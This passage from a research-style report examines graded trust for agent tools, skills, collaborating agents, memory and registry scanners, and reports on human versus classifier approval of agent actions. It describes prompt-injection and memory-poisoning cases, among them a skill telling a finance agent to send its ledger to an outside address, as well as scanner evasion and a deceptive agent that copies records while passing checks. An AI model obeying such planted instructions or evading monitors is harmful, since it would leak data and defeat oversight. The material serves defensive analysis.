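The simulation had three suppliers, 15 agents and 30 tools. On average, a fault affected 7.71 services with no trust model, 3.82 when each supplier monitored only its own tools, and 3.01 with shared notifications. These figures depend heavily on the assumed average delay in noticing a fault, which is three hours without a trust model and 55 milliseconds with notifications. Private links between each pair of suppliers would have reduced the number to 3.24, so most of the gain over separate monitoring came from notifying customers at all. Sharma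 and colleagues leave a comparison with a simpler three-state scheme to future work, so it is unclear what the intermediate states add. Their prototype passed functional tests. They did not model suppliers who cheat, though they acknowledge that suppliers have reason to exaggerate a competitor's faults and hide their own.

### Tiers and levels for skills

A skill can cause harm through its text alone, before any of its scripts run. *SoK: Agentic Skills* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable skills for agents, proposes four tiers of access:

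1. The agent sees only the skill's name and description.
2. The agent also reads the skill's instructions.
3. The skill can take actions, but the user approves each one or the actions run in a restricted sandbox.
4. The skill acts without individual approval, within preset limits and under monitoring.

The second tier lets an agent inspect a skill without giving the skill permission to act, but the survey warns that this may offer no protection. Suppose a month-end skill contains an instruction to send the ledger to an outside address for backup. After reading it, the finance agent may send the ledger with its own email tool, which in practice moves the skill to the third tier. To prevent this, the host has to block the agent's tools while it reads the instructions, or put the tools behind a separate approval step.

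Even a description in the first tier could trick an agent into loading the skill at a higher tier. The survey therefore recommends that the host software control every promotion, whatever the skill's files request. Untrusted skills should start at the first tier and move up only with evidence of where they came from. A skill can move from supervised to autonomous use after several reliable uses, but a single safety violation should demote it.

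The survey does not specify the number of uses or the tier to which a skill falls. By the rule of three, even 300 supervised uses without a violation would only rule out accidental violation rates above about 1%.

In *The Agentic Company OS*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) propose a different set of permission levels, for skills within a company's own systems. At *shadow*, the agent drafts an action but never carries it out. At *assist*, a person approves each draft. At *autonomous-sampled*, the agent acts and a person checks a sample afterwards. At *full*, the agent acts freely and the company audits the records later. The first level is useful for a newcomer because staff can compare the agent's drafts on real work with what they would have done.

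Each skill has its own level, so a finance agent could look up invoices at the full level while its skill for changing bank details stays at assist. Legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions need a person's approval even if the agent has a good record elsewhere.

In this design, only a person can raise a level, but ordinary software with fixed rules, not a language model, may lower one after a severe regression. This makes sense because a mistaken demotion usually wastes some time, while a mistaken promotion may let an attacker act unsupervised. But a person then has to review every skill that deserves more freedom. Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how ordinary successes and failures should affect the decision.

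Each skill's own file stores its level, which agents can read but not change. When the agent tries to act, fixed code outside the model checks the level against a verified copy of the file. This stops a compromised model from ignoring the limit, but the check covers only which skill is acting. A skill with permission to send email could still send the wrong contents, and the levels don't restrict what an agent may read.

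Agents may also revise a skill's instructions as they learn from results. The skill keeps its level after a revision, so a skill that earned full autonomy with one set of instructions could later run with another. Larsen and Moghaddam recognise that a poisoned result could steer such a revision. Returning a skill to the assist level after any substantial rewrite would be safer, although frequent improvements would then create frequent reviews.

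Nobody has tested either ladder. For a pilot, Larsen and Moghaddam suggest measuring how long skills take to reach full autonomy, how often they regress, and how often they have to be rolled back. The last two measures seem essential, because a team that reports only the first has a reason to promote skills early.

### Collaborating agents and the trust-vulnerability paradox

Trusting its collaborators lets an agent finish more work, but it also lets a hostile collaborator do more damage. If the finance agent accepts an outside dispute-handling agent's claims without checking them, it settles disputes faster but may also hand over records or powers that the other agent should not have. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu et al., 2025) calls this the trust-vulnerability paradox. In the paper's experiments, raising the level of trust between agents steadily increased information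 exposure and permission drift beyond what the task required.

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, try to escape the paradox by splitting trust into five layers. These cover the accuracy of an agent's claims, its cooperative behaviour, whether it keeps to its role, its social accountability and its institutional governance. An agent receives a capability, such as writing to a file, only if

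overall trust ≥ the capability's threshold, and trust in each required layer ≥ that layer's threshold

The controller recalculates this at every step and withdraws the capability as soon as either condition fails.

Each layer has a Beta score in which old evidence fades and, in the simulation, a failure counts three times as much as a success. An agent that passes a share ρ of its checks in some layer eventually settles at

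trust = ρ ÷ (ρ + 3(1 − ρ))

A pass rate of 90% gives a score of 0.75, 80% gives about 0.57, and 30% gives 0.125.

Two further rules stop good manners from hiding bad information. First, a deficit in accuracy reduces the trust in every layer that depends on it. Suppose the dispute agent scores 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 in the other four layers, and that each of those depends on accuracy with a strength of 0.5. Each 0.9 then becomes

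0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.2)) = 0.54

Second, the overall score is an average that gives most of its weight to the lowest values. With the simulation's settings and equal weights for the layers, it comes to about 0.26. A plain average of the original five scores would have been 0.76, which would have let the agent keep its access under a threshold of 0.55.

Nipu and colleagues prove that high behavioural trust cannot compensate for a collapse in an agent's accuracy if every other layer depends on accuracy and the threshold is high enough. The proof assumes that the controller has an informative check for each layer. A dispute agent that gives accurate answers while secretly copying supplier records may pass the accuracy check every time.

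They then simulated an agent that behaved well for 80 steps, after which its chance of passing an accuracy check fell to 30% while its behaviour stayed agreeable. Over 400 runs, the controller withdrew the capability an average of 3.1 steps after the change. It may have acted this quickly only because the agent was already close to losing access. With these settings, three steps would lower the agent's accuracy score only from about 0.75 to 0.68. For the overall score to fall below 0.55 so soon, it must have been barely above 0.55 while the agent was still honest.

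A controller set this tightly could also cut off honest agents after a few mistakes. An agent that passes 75% of its checks settles at 0.5 and would lose the capability permanently. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often honest agents lost access or how much work groups of agents completed under the rule. Their numerical simulation contained no language models, so it did not test the half of the paradox about task success.

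### A public registry of agent reputations

Before relying on its own observations, a company might want to see records of how a collaborating agent has behaved elsewhere. ERC-8004 is a standard for publishing such records on Ethereum, a public blockchain. It has three registries, for identity, reputation and validation.

In the ERC-8004 standard, the identity registry gives each agent a token that its owner can transfer, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes. Clients post feedback in the reputation registry. Each record holds a number, up to two category tags and a reference to the service used, according to *erc8004 0.4.0*, the Docs.rs documentation for a programming library that supports the standard. The validation registry is meant for independent checks, for example by someone who repeats the agent's work and loses a deposit if their report is false.

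The standard, hosted on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site, leaves scoring largely to outside services. A high rating doesn't grant an agent any permissions, so each company has to decide which ratings to believe and what access they justify. Feedback is tied to the agent's token number, so anyone who buys the token also acquires the feedback.

Measurements suggest that the independent checks barely exist yet. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (April 2026) covers only identity and reputation because the validation registry had no meaningful contents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026) found no live deployment of that registry on the blockchains it examined. A company that consults ERC-8004 today therefore sees mostly unchecked feedback, which one party posing as many could have written. Such feedback might help a company decide which agents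 to try, but it is weak grounds for skipping the early stages of probation.

### Admitting outside information step by step

It is impractical for a company to keep every incoming email on probation for a week. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) applies gradual trust within a single task. When the task begins, the system trusts only the user's request. After each tool call, a small language model splits the result into segments and labels each one as related or unrelated to the task. It condenses the related segments and adds them to the trusted information, which helps it judge the next result.

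For example, a user asks the finance agent to pay a supplier's March invoice. The agent finds an email with the invoice number, some small talk and a hidden instruction to forward the ledger. ATrust should admit the invoice number and leave out the rest. When the agent next looks up that number, the model can identify the matching record as relevant more easily than it could from the user's request alone.

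ATrust tests for relevance rather than honesty, so a forged account number on the March invoice would probably pass because it is highly relevant to paying the invoice. Zhang and Lu designed ATrust to stop outsiders from hijacking the agent with planted instructions. They assume the tools themselves are trustworthy, so ATrust would not protect against a hostile invoice server.

They tested ATrust with working language models on two sets of tasks. AgentDyn, the harder set, has 60 long tasks and 560 attacks, and its documents often contain instructions that the agent needs to follow. The table gives the AgentDyn results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent. CaMeL derives its security rules mainly from the user's request, and PIGuard filters out text that it classes as malicious.

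| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ATrust | 63.3% | 61.1% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but also kept the agent from completing any task. ATrust raised the completion rate, perhaps because the agent had less irrelevant text to deal with, although the gain without attacks was about six tasks out of 60. On AgentDojo, the easier set, ATrust sometimes lowered completion: from 66.6% to 61.0% without attacks with GPT-4o-mini, and from 61.5% to 54.9% under attack with Claude 3.5 Haiku. ATrust also used 9 to 16% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for).

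The gradual expansion seems to matter more for security than for task success. In tests with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Zhang and Lu kept the labelling model but let it compare each result only with the user's original request. The share of AgentDyn tasks completed under attack fell from 46.2% with the full system to 42.6%, while successful attacks rose from 3.6% to 14.0%.

The special training of the labelling model mattered even more. When a model about a hundred times larger but without this training was used instead, 35.1% of attacks succeeded. Attackers who knew about the defence raised their success rate from 3.6% to 12.1% by adding a sentence declaring that all the sources were trusted and useful. ATrust has no step for removing wrongly admitted information, which can therefore influence the rest of the task.

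### Endorsed and unendorsed memory

Many agents also keep notes between sessions, and a planted instruction can remain there for months. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides this memory by origin. The system treats as trusted what the user typed and any exact value that someone has confirmed. Everything else from websites, files and tools stays unendorsed, no matter how long it has been stored or how often the agent has retrieved it.

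The agent that plans and acts cannot read unendorsed memory. A second model, which has no tools, searches that memory and returns only a numbered reference that hides the content. If the finance agent needs a supplier's account number from an old email, it receives the reference and asks for confirmation. The confirmation gate shows the exact number, the user's original instruction and the source. A person, a language model or both can then decide whether to endorse the number for the payment tool. If they do, the agent can reuse it there without asking again.

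Jiang and colleagues prove that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or that someone endorsed for that tool. They also prove that hidden memory can affect the agent's behaviour only through what the gate displays. They used the proof assistant Lean to check the proofs for the single-user system. The proofs assume that labels and displays are correct, and that whoever confirms a value means to authorise it.

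The endorsement is also broader than it may appear, because it restricts only the exact value and the tool, not the purpose, date or other details of a payment. A clerk who confirms an account number for one supplier's invoice has also authorised the agent to use it in a payment labelled with another supplier's name. A company could close this gap by tying each account number to a supplier in its own payment software.

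The main drawback is that the gate sometimes refuses information the agent needs. On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark for attacks through memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 97% across seven kinds of ordinary task when the gate always decided correctly. Its average fell to 93% when it made the decisions itself, and to 87% and 83% when two small Qwen models made them. Kimi-K2.5 fell further, from 91% with a perfect gate to 71% with the worse of the small models. When the four main models made their own decisions, they wrongly refused between 9 and 14% of harmless requests.

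With an ordinary retrieval memory and no defence, GPT-5.4 scored 99%, but 20% of attacks succeeded. Under PerMIT, it scored 89% with a perfect gate and 83% when it checked its own requests. Sonnet scored 86% with the undefended retrieval memory and did better under PerMIT. PerMIT also changes how the agent searches its memory, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of security on the scores.

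No attack succeeded when a language model controlled the gate. But at most 10% succeeded even when the gate accepted everything, so most of the attacks failed for other reasons. With only 20 attack cases per configuration, the true success rate with the language model could still be as high as 13.9%.

Jiang and colleagues extend the system to memory that many users share. Once ten users or agents have confirmed an entry for a tool, others can use it without confirming it themselves. The chance that a poisoned entry gets through in one attempt is at most

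(1 − q)^(10 − f) + the chance of winning a disputed case

where q is the chance that an honest reviewer spots the poison, and f is the number of identities the attacker controls. With q at 0.6 and two hostile identities, the first term is about 0.07% and the second 0.83%, for a total of 0.9%. An attacker with ten identities could supply all the confirmations alone. The first term would then be 1, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

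In a live test, groups of up to 90 agents built shared notes on telecom support tasks, and none of 12 planted instructions became community-confirmed. With only 12 attempts, the true success rate of such attacks could still be up to 22%. Pooled over the group sizes tested, the notes raised new agents' task scores by about 14 percentage points with Sonnet and 11 with Kimi-K2.5, but made no clear difference with GLM-5. Besides reducing repeated checks, shared endorsement can therefore make agents more useful with some models.

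### Gradual demotion or immediate revocation

The six designs differ most in what should happen when trust falls. The table lists their rules and the kind of test each has had. Only ATrust and PerMIT have results with working language models, and those results come from benchmarks, not from everyday use in a company.

| Design | What earns more access | What reduces access | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
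| Tools: Sharma and colleagues | A week with few anomalies | Falling scores, over at least 28 hours from Trusted to Revoked | Simulation, and functional tests of a prototype |
| Skills: *SoK: Agentic Skills* | Several reliable uses under supervision | A single safety violation | None |
| Skills: Larsen and Moghaddam | A person's decision | A severe regression | None |
| Collaborating agents: Nipu and colleagues | Scores above every threshold | Any score below its threshold, at the next step | Numerical simulation |
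| Outside information: Zhang and Lu | Relevance to the current task | No removal step | Language models on two benchmarks |
| Memory: Jiang and colleagues | Confirmation of an exact value, or ten confirmations for shared use | For shared entries, a freeze after a rejection, then a panel's decision | Language models on benchmarks, and simulation of the shared system |

Sharma and colleagues demote slowly because a false alarm can interrupt a service that other systems need. As a result, a compromised tool keeps full access for at least 24 hours after the first alarm and can still read for another four hours. Nipu and colleagues instead use a controller that stops a failing agent within a few steps, but it may also stop an honest agent after a run of poor results.

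The better choice depends on how often alarms are real and what each mistake costs. Let q be the share of alarms that are real, L the loss if a compromised component keeps its access during the waiting period, and D the cost of cutting off a sound one. If the wait would be long enough to clear up a false alarm, immediate revocation is cheaper when

q > D ÷ (D + L)

Suppose a day without the invoice server costs the company 2,000 dollars in clerks' time. If the server can change bank details, a compromised one might cost 100,000 dollars in that day, so the company should cut it off after an alarm if even 2% of alarms are real. If the server can only look up invoices and a leak would cost about 500 dollars, the company should cut it off only if at least 80% of alarms are real.

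This suggests applying different rules to different permissions of the same component. The company could suspend the server's write access at the first credible alarm and let it keep looking up invoices while somebody investigates. Sharma and colleagues already have a state for this, Restricted, but a Trusted tool must spend a day in Monitored first. Skipping that day would remove most of the danger with little disruption to the service. Where reading is dangerous too, as with payroll or medical records, the company would also have to suspend read access.

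A customer with something to fall back on doesn't need to wait for a tool's official state to change before it stops using the tool. In Sharma and colleagues' worked example, the other supplier's agent stops using the faulty tool at the first notice and falls back on its own settings. A company with no other way of finding invoices will be tempted to wait for the official change.

Immediate revocation is riskier when it relies on someone else's report. If one complaint could remove a component everywhere, a competitor could shut down a rival's tool with a false one. Jiang and colleagues address this problem in their shared memory. A rejection stops an entry from gaining further trust and attaches a visible warning, but users can still confirm the entry for themselves. Up to 31 later users who need the entry then serve as a panel. Twelve rejections remove it from shared use, and 20 acceptances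 clear it.

That seems a sensible way to treat reports from strangers, while evidence from the company's own logs can justify acting at once.

Even immediate revocation only prevents further harm. Sharma and colleagues add a search of the tool's earlier actions to find what may need reversing. In their invented example, the search finds 847 configuration changes and traces them to three affected services, so the operator can begin with the most important ones. By default the search goes back 72 hours. If the invoice server had altered a supplier's account number five days before anyone noticed, the search would miss the change, and the next payment would still go to the thief.

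## How well automated checks judge a component at first contact

Every staged design has to assign a component to a stage before it has any record, and registries receive far more components than people can read. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw, grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in three months of 2026. Fewer than 2% of those skills had any user comments. Many registries therefore rely on automated scanners to vet components at first contact.

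### What scanners inspect

The simplest scanners search a component's files for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. These scans take seconds, and the same file always gets the same result. But fixed rules detect only what their writers anticipated, and they often miss harmful instructions in plain English. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners on 1,477 skills from seven collections. In one collection, where most attacks were written in ordinary language, the rules of two leading scanners caught 7.5% and 11.8% of the malicious skills. Adding a language model raised these rates to 96.8% and 64.5% respectively.

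Other scanners, such as VirusTotal, look for known malware. VirusTotal combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines and services that rate web addresses. It works best on files and addresses that somebody has already reported, and it can't tell whether a skill asks for more authority than its task requires. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that VirusTotal's catch rate varied by 66 percentage points depending on the test set. It ranked near the top on malicious skills from public sources and near the bottom on a broader set. Two accounts had published 81% of the public examples, so the good result may largely reflect one campaign that antivirus firms already knew about.

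A language model can read a skill's instructions and compare its stated purpose with what its files would do. NVIDIA's SkillSpector works partly this way. The model judges only what it is given, and its verdict can change from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues ran four such scanners three times on the same skills from a public registry, between 16% and 64% of the skills received inconsistent verdicts, depending on the scanner. Scanning a skill cost between 0.04 and 55 cents on average, and the more expensive combinations of scanner and model were no more accurate.

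Sandbox testing runs the component in isolation and records what it does. Guo and colleagues used it to check the malicious skills they had generated for their benchmark. A coding agent loaded each skill in a container, and they kept the skill only if the intended harm occurred. The harm occurred for 94.5% of the attacks through code but only 75.8% of those through instructions, which depend on the agent's cooperation. A skill that does nothing harmful in one test may therefore still cause harm with another model or another request. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues consider sandbox testing the most accurate signal of risk, but expensive to run across a whole registry.

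All four methods have less material to check when the supplier runs the component. The company can scan the invoice-lookup server's tool definitions and test its answers, but it can't inspect code on the supplier's machines.

### Three scanners and 67,453 skills

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills, using a snapshot from 31 May 2026. The researchers work at the OpenClaw Foundation and at NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. VirusTotal flagged 7.7% of the skills, a set of fixed rules flagged 6.6%, and SkillSpector flagged 48.7%. Only 468 skills, or 0.69%, had flags from all three. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had a flag from just one scanner.

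| Pair of scanners | Flagged by both | Flagged by at least one | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and fixed rules | 586 | 9,073 | 6.5% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 34,795 | 9.4% |
| Fixed rules and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 33,779 | 10.4% |

The highest overlap, 10.4%, is low mainly because SkillSpector raised more than seven times as many flags as the fixed rules. Even if it had flagged every skill that the rules flagged, the overlap would have been only 13.5%. It flagged 79% of them, compared with 49% of all skills. The three pairs of scanners agreed somewhat more often than chance would produce, with Cohen's kappa between 0.045 and 0.082, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

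Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners specialise in different dangers. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's final review classified as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector only 6.8%. However, SkillSpector had results for only 14 of the 206 and had flagged all 14, so the comparison gives very little evidence about what it would have missed.

### What disagreement shows without ground truth

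If two scanners answer the same yes-or-no question differently, one of them must be wrong. VirusTotal and SkillSpector differed on 31,509 skills when a missing result is counted as no flag. If both were trying to identify malicious skills, their error rates would add up to at least 46.7%. We can't tell from the disagreement how many of those errors each scanner made, and both may also be wrong about skills on which they agree.

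The two scanners also check for different things. SkillSpector warns about risky capabilities, which a user may have good reason to accept. It gave a score of 100 to a skill that openly copies meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login, but ClawHub's review cleared that skill. About a third of the skills that the review cleared had a SkillSpector warning.

ClawHub's verdicts can't show which scanner is right, because a language model produced them after reading the scanners' results. A scanner could match the final verdict only because it influenced that verdict. Koc and colleagues call the verdicts "silver" labels and warn against treating them as ground truth.

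In a small independent check by Xiong and Zhang, two people with experience in software security examined 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanner results, then resolved their differences. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a broader category than malice. A scanner based on a language model had caught 61% of the skills they flagged, VirusTotal 25%, and fixed rules 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These percentages are weighted to represent a pool of 276 skills whose exact files were still available, so they may not hold for the whole registry.

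### Accuracy on labelled skills

Larger tests use skills that researchers have already labelled as malicious or harmless. In tests by Yang and colleagues, skill-vetter, a community tool that guides a coding agent through a review, performed best overall. With the model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. Cisco's skill-scanner, which one registry uses, caught 95.1% with the same model but wrongly flagged 17.8%. ClawHub's own fixed rules raised no false alarms but caught only 7.4% of malicious skills.

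Many false alarms came from ordinary operations that resemble theft. Access to credentials or local settings accounted for 36% of the findings behind the false alarms. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued the key. In 64% to 90% of the misses by scanners with language models, the scanner detected the harmful content but rated it too low to block the skill or dismissed it during review.

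Better instructions helped with both problems on one benchmark. Yang and colleagues told skill-vetter to consider whether an operation serves the skill's purpose, among other changes, and tested it on 300 new skills from that benchmark. With GPT-5.4, false alarms fell from about 66 to 9 out of 150, and misses fell from about 11 to 6 out of 150. On another benchmark, which had played no part in the earlier analysis, the changes did not reduce misses by skill-vetter with Qwen3.6. That combination had missed only 7% of malicious skills in the main test, but here it missed about 109 of 154 before the changes and 114 after them.

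Cisco's scanner produced widely different results in three separate evaluations. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested it on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, while *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) used skills from sources kept out of the benchmark's training data.

| Evaluation | Version of Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Fixed rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
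| Yang and colleagues | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Default | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With a language model | 85% | 67% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Local analysis | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of threshold. Yang and colleagues counted a skill as blocked if it had one high-severity finding, while *The Devil Wears Markdown* used the number of alerts for the default version. A company therefore can't rely on a single published accuracy figure and would need to test the scanner, with the settings it plans to use, on components like those it installs.

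### Running MCP servers at scale

Most studies of MCP security have scanned source code or a small number of working servers. In *MCPZoo*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to run servers in bulk. They collected projects from six public directories and removed copies by comparing addresses and grouping similar text and code. An AI agent then tried to build each server in a container, using any error messages to correct the next attempt. A server counted as working only if it ran and answered basic requests, such as one for its list of tools. The first release had 90,146 servers, of which 14,206 worked.

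In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) expanded the collection to 64,611 unique servers, out of 113,927 in total, and could run more than 37,000 of them for analysis. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample checked by hand were correct. Results were also inconsistent between scanners.

A warning that applies to 97% of servers would be nearly useless for choosing between them, even if the scanners never missed a malicious one. If 1% of servers were malicious, a flag would raise the probability that a particular server was malicious from 1% to about 1.03%. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP registries, cites an earlier analysis that used a different method and found general vulnerabilities in only 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. The figures probably differ because the tools count different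 things as risks and also because they make errors at different rates.

Chen and colleagues manually checked individual alerts, and one server can have several, so their result doesn't show that half of the flagged servers are safe. A correct alert may also point to a programming mistake rather than malice.

More specialised scanners can be more precise. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes SCAN-MCP, which traces how data could move through a server's tools and then checks each suspected problem against the code. Sandbox tests confirmed 124 of 150 reports (83%) from a subset of 100 servers. Nineteen of the confirmed problems involved a chain of tools and didn't occur when the researchers tested only the final tool. A company that approves tools one at a time could miss such problems. But SCAN-MCP looks for vulnerabilities, so a good result wouldn't show that the supplier is honest.

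### How 1,000 newcomers produce 108 flags

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious components are rare. Suppose 1,000 new components arrive and 10 are malicious. A scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

correct flags = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 990 × 0.1 = 99

The scanner flags 108 components, 9 of which are malicious, and misses one malicious component. The scan is still useful because only one of the 892 unflagged components is malicious, compared with one in 100 components before the scan.

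Human reviewers have the harder job of checking the flagged components. At 20 minutes each, this takes 36 hours, or four hours for each malicious component found, compared with 333 hours to read all 1,000. But 11 of every 12 flagged components are harmless, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 92% of the time.

The next table applies the same assumption of 10 malicious components in 1,000 to measured catch rates and false-alarm rates.

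| Scanner and test | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, Yang and colleagues | 9.3 | 0.7 | 62 | 13% |
| Cisco with Qwen3.6, Yang and colleagues | 9.5 | 0.5 | 176 | 5% |
| Cisco default, *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 9.1 | 0.9 | 545 | 1.6% |
| ClawHub's fixed rules, Yang and colleagues | 0.7 | 9.3 | 0 | 100% |

The last row leaves reviewers with almost nothing to do, but nearly all the attackers get in.

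Malicious components may also be rarer than 1 in 100. Yang and colleagues cite a study that identified 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 1.6 per 1,000. At that rate, only about one in 70 flags from the scanner in the example would be correct. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills and could confirm malicious intent in only 95, so the true share may be lower still, although the original study may also have missed some malicious skills.

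Tests with a realistic majority of harmless files show the same effect. *SkillGate* (2026) used 1,650 skill files, 150 of them (9.1%) malicious. At its best setting, one rule-based scanner wrongly flagged 261 of the 1,500 harmless files. The scanner's reported scores imply that it caught about 71 of the malicious ones. Roughly one flag in five was therefore correct, even though malicious files were far more common than in the example.

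Requiring two scanners to agree would shorten the queue. If both had the accuracy in the example and made their mistakes independently, they would both flag about 18 of the 1,000 components, and 8 of those would be attackers. This would also miss two attackers instead of one. Real scanners share some causes of error, such as treating any access to credentials as a warning sign, so the queue would probably be longer.

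### Filtering crude attacks and ordering the queue

These calculations assume that attackers do not adapt to the scanner. Judson and Hess reported in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) that they got past ClawHub's malicious-skill detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners built into the skills.sh registry. If all ten attackers in the example could also evade the scanner, it would still raise 99 flags, all of them false alarms.

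The people who run scanners generally don't claim that scanning is enough. OpenClaw described its use of VirusTotal as "not a silver bullet". They argue that a scan that takes little effort removes crude attacks and leaves people more time for the rest. Many of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sources came from the same two accounts, which supports this argument. A scanner that recognises a repeated attack can remove hundreds of copies without anyone reading them.

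ClawHub goes further than this argument supports. Under the process OpenClaw describes, ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. The registry also rescans active skills every day. A company would do better to treat a clean scan as permission to begin probation, perhaps with test data only, than as a reason to skip it.

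Scanners can also help reviewers decide where to look first. Xiong and Zhang favour a prioritised review queue over an automatic blocklist, provided someone first checks how reliable the signals are. *SkillSieve* (2026) screened 390 labelled skills, 55 of them malicious, in stages. The first stage flagged all 55 along with 106 harmless ones. The second reduced the false alarms to 28 without missing any malicious skills. A final "jury" stage cleared 23 of the false alarms and sent four disputed cases to people. Four cases are much easier to review carefully than 161, but SkillSieve chose its first threshold using the same 390 skills and may do worse on new ones.

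A company can shorten its review queue by reviewing flagged components only when they are due for wider access. If a check flags the invoice-lookup server while it handles made-up invoices, the company can keep it on those invoices until somebody has time to investigate. Some components will never prove useful enough to promote, so nobody will need to review them. Among the rest, the company could start with those that request the most power. It would need a fairly high threshold for this, because Xiong and Zhang found signs of at least one privileged capability, such as running commands or using the network, in 85% of readable ClawHub skills. Only 25% showed signs of four or more.

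## Experiments on people who approve agent actions

A shorter review queue only helps if reviewers notice problems in the items that remain. The invoice-lookup server's third stage also depends on this, because a clerk has to confirm each change the server makes. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how well people review AI agents' actions, and participants in the largest one did very poorly.

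### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic made its classifier the default reviewer of actions on most Claude Code plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the study behind that decision. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, which took place in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

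The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

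Letting either a tester or the classifier block a command would have stopped 943 commands in this study, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Presumably, many of the commands that the classifier missed looked harmless to people too.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only a small part of the testers' misses, because they missed about 83% of the commands even early on. If they had kept up the early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143.

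### How far the result carries

With this many testers, sampling error is small: the 95% interval runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%. The doubts are about the design.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they lost nothing by approving a destructive command in a throwaway environment, and they may have mainly wanted to finish the paid task. Older research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an experiment by Schechter and colleagues in which 57 people saw a security warning while logging in to a bank's website. Overall, 53% continued past the warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. People guarding their own code would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even if they caught three times as many, they would catch fewer than half as many as the classifier.

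Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have had riskier projects. A model, not a person, graded the harm.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and the classifier lets the agent work for longer without stopping. It does not explain how it chose the dangerous commands. If they resembled the examples used to develop the classifier, the 89% would overstate how well it catches dangerous commands in general. Anthropic also does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In *Auto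 mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article of the same name, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the overall gap. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different groups of people. If the researchers chose the position of the planted prompt at random, the two groups should be similar in other respects. Anthropic doesn't say whether they did, only that the swap came partway through the session.

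The planted prompt's position was not randomised, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. People who approve without reading get through more prompts in an hour than people who check each one. Long sessions may also have involved different tasks, or commands that were harder to tell apart. Randomising the position would remove most of this problem, though some testers would still finish before reaching their planted prompt. The direction of the change is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

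### Rules that send the question back

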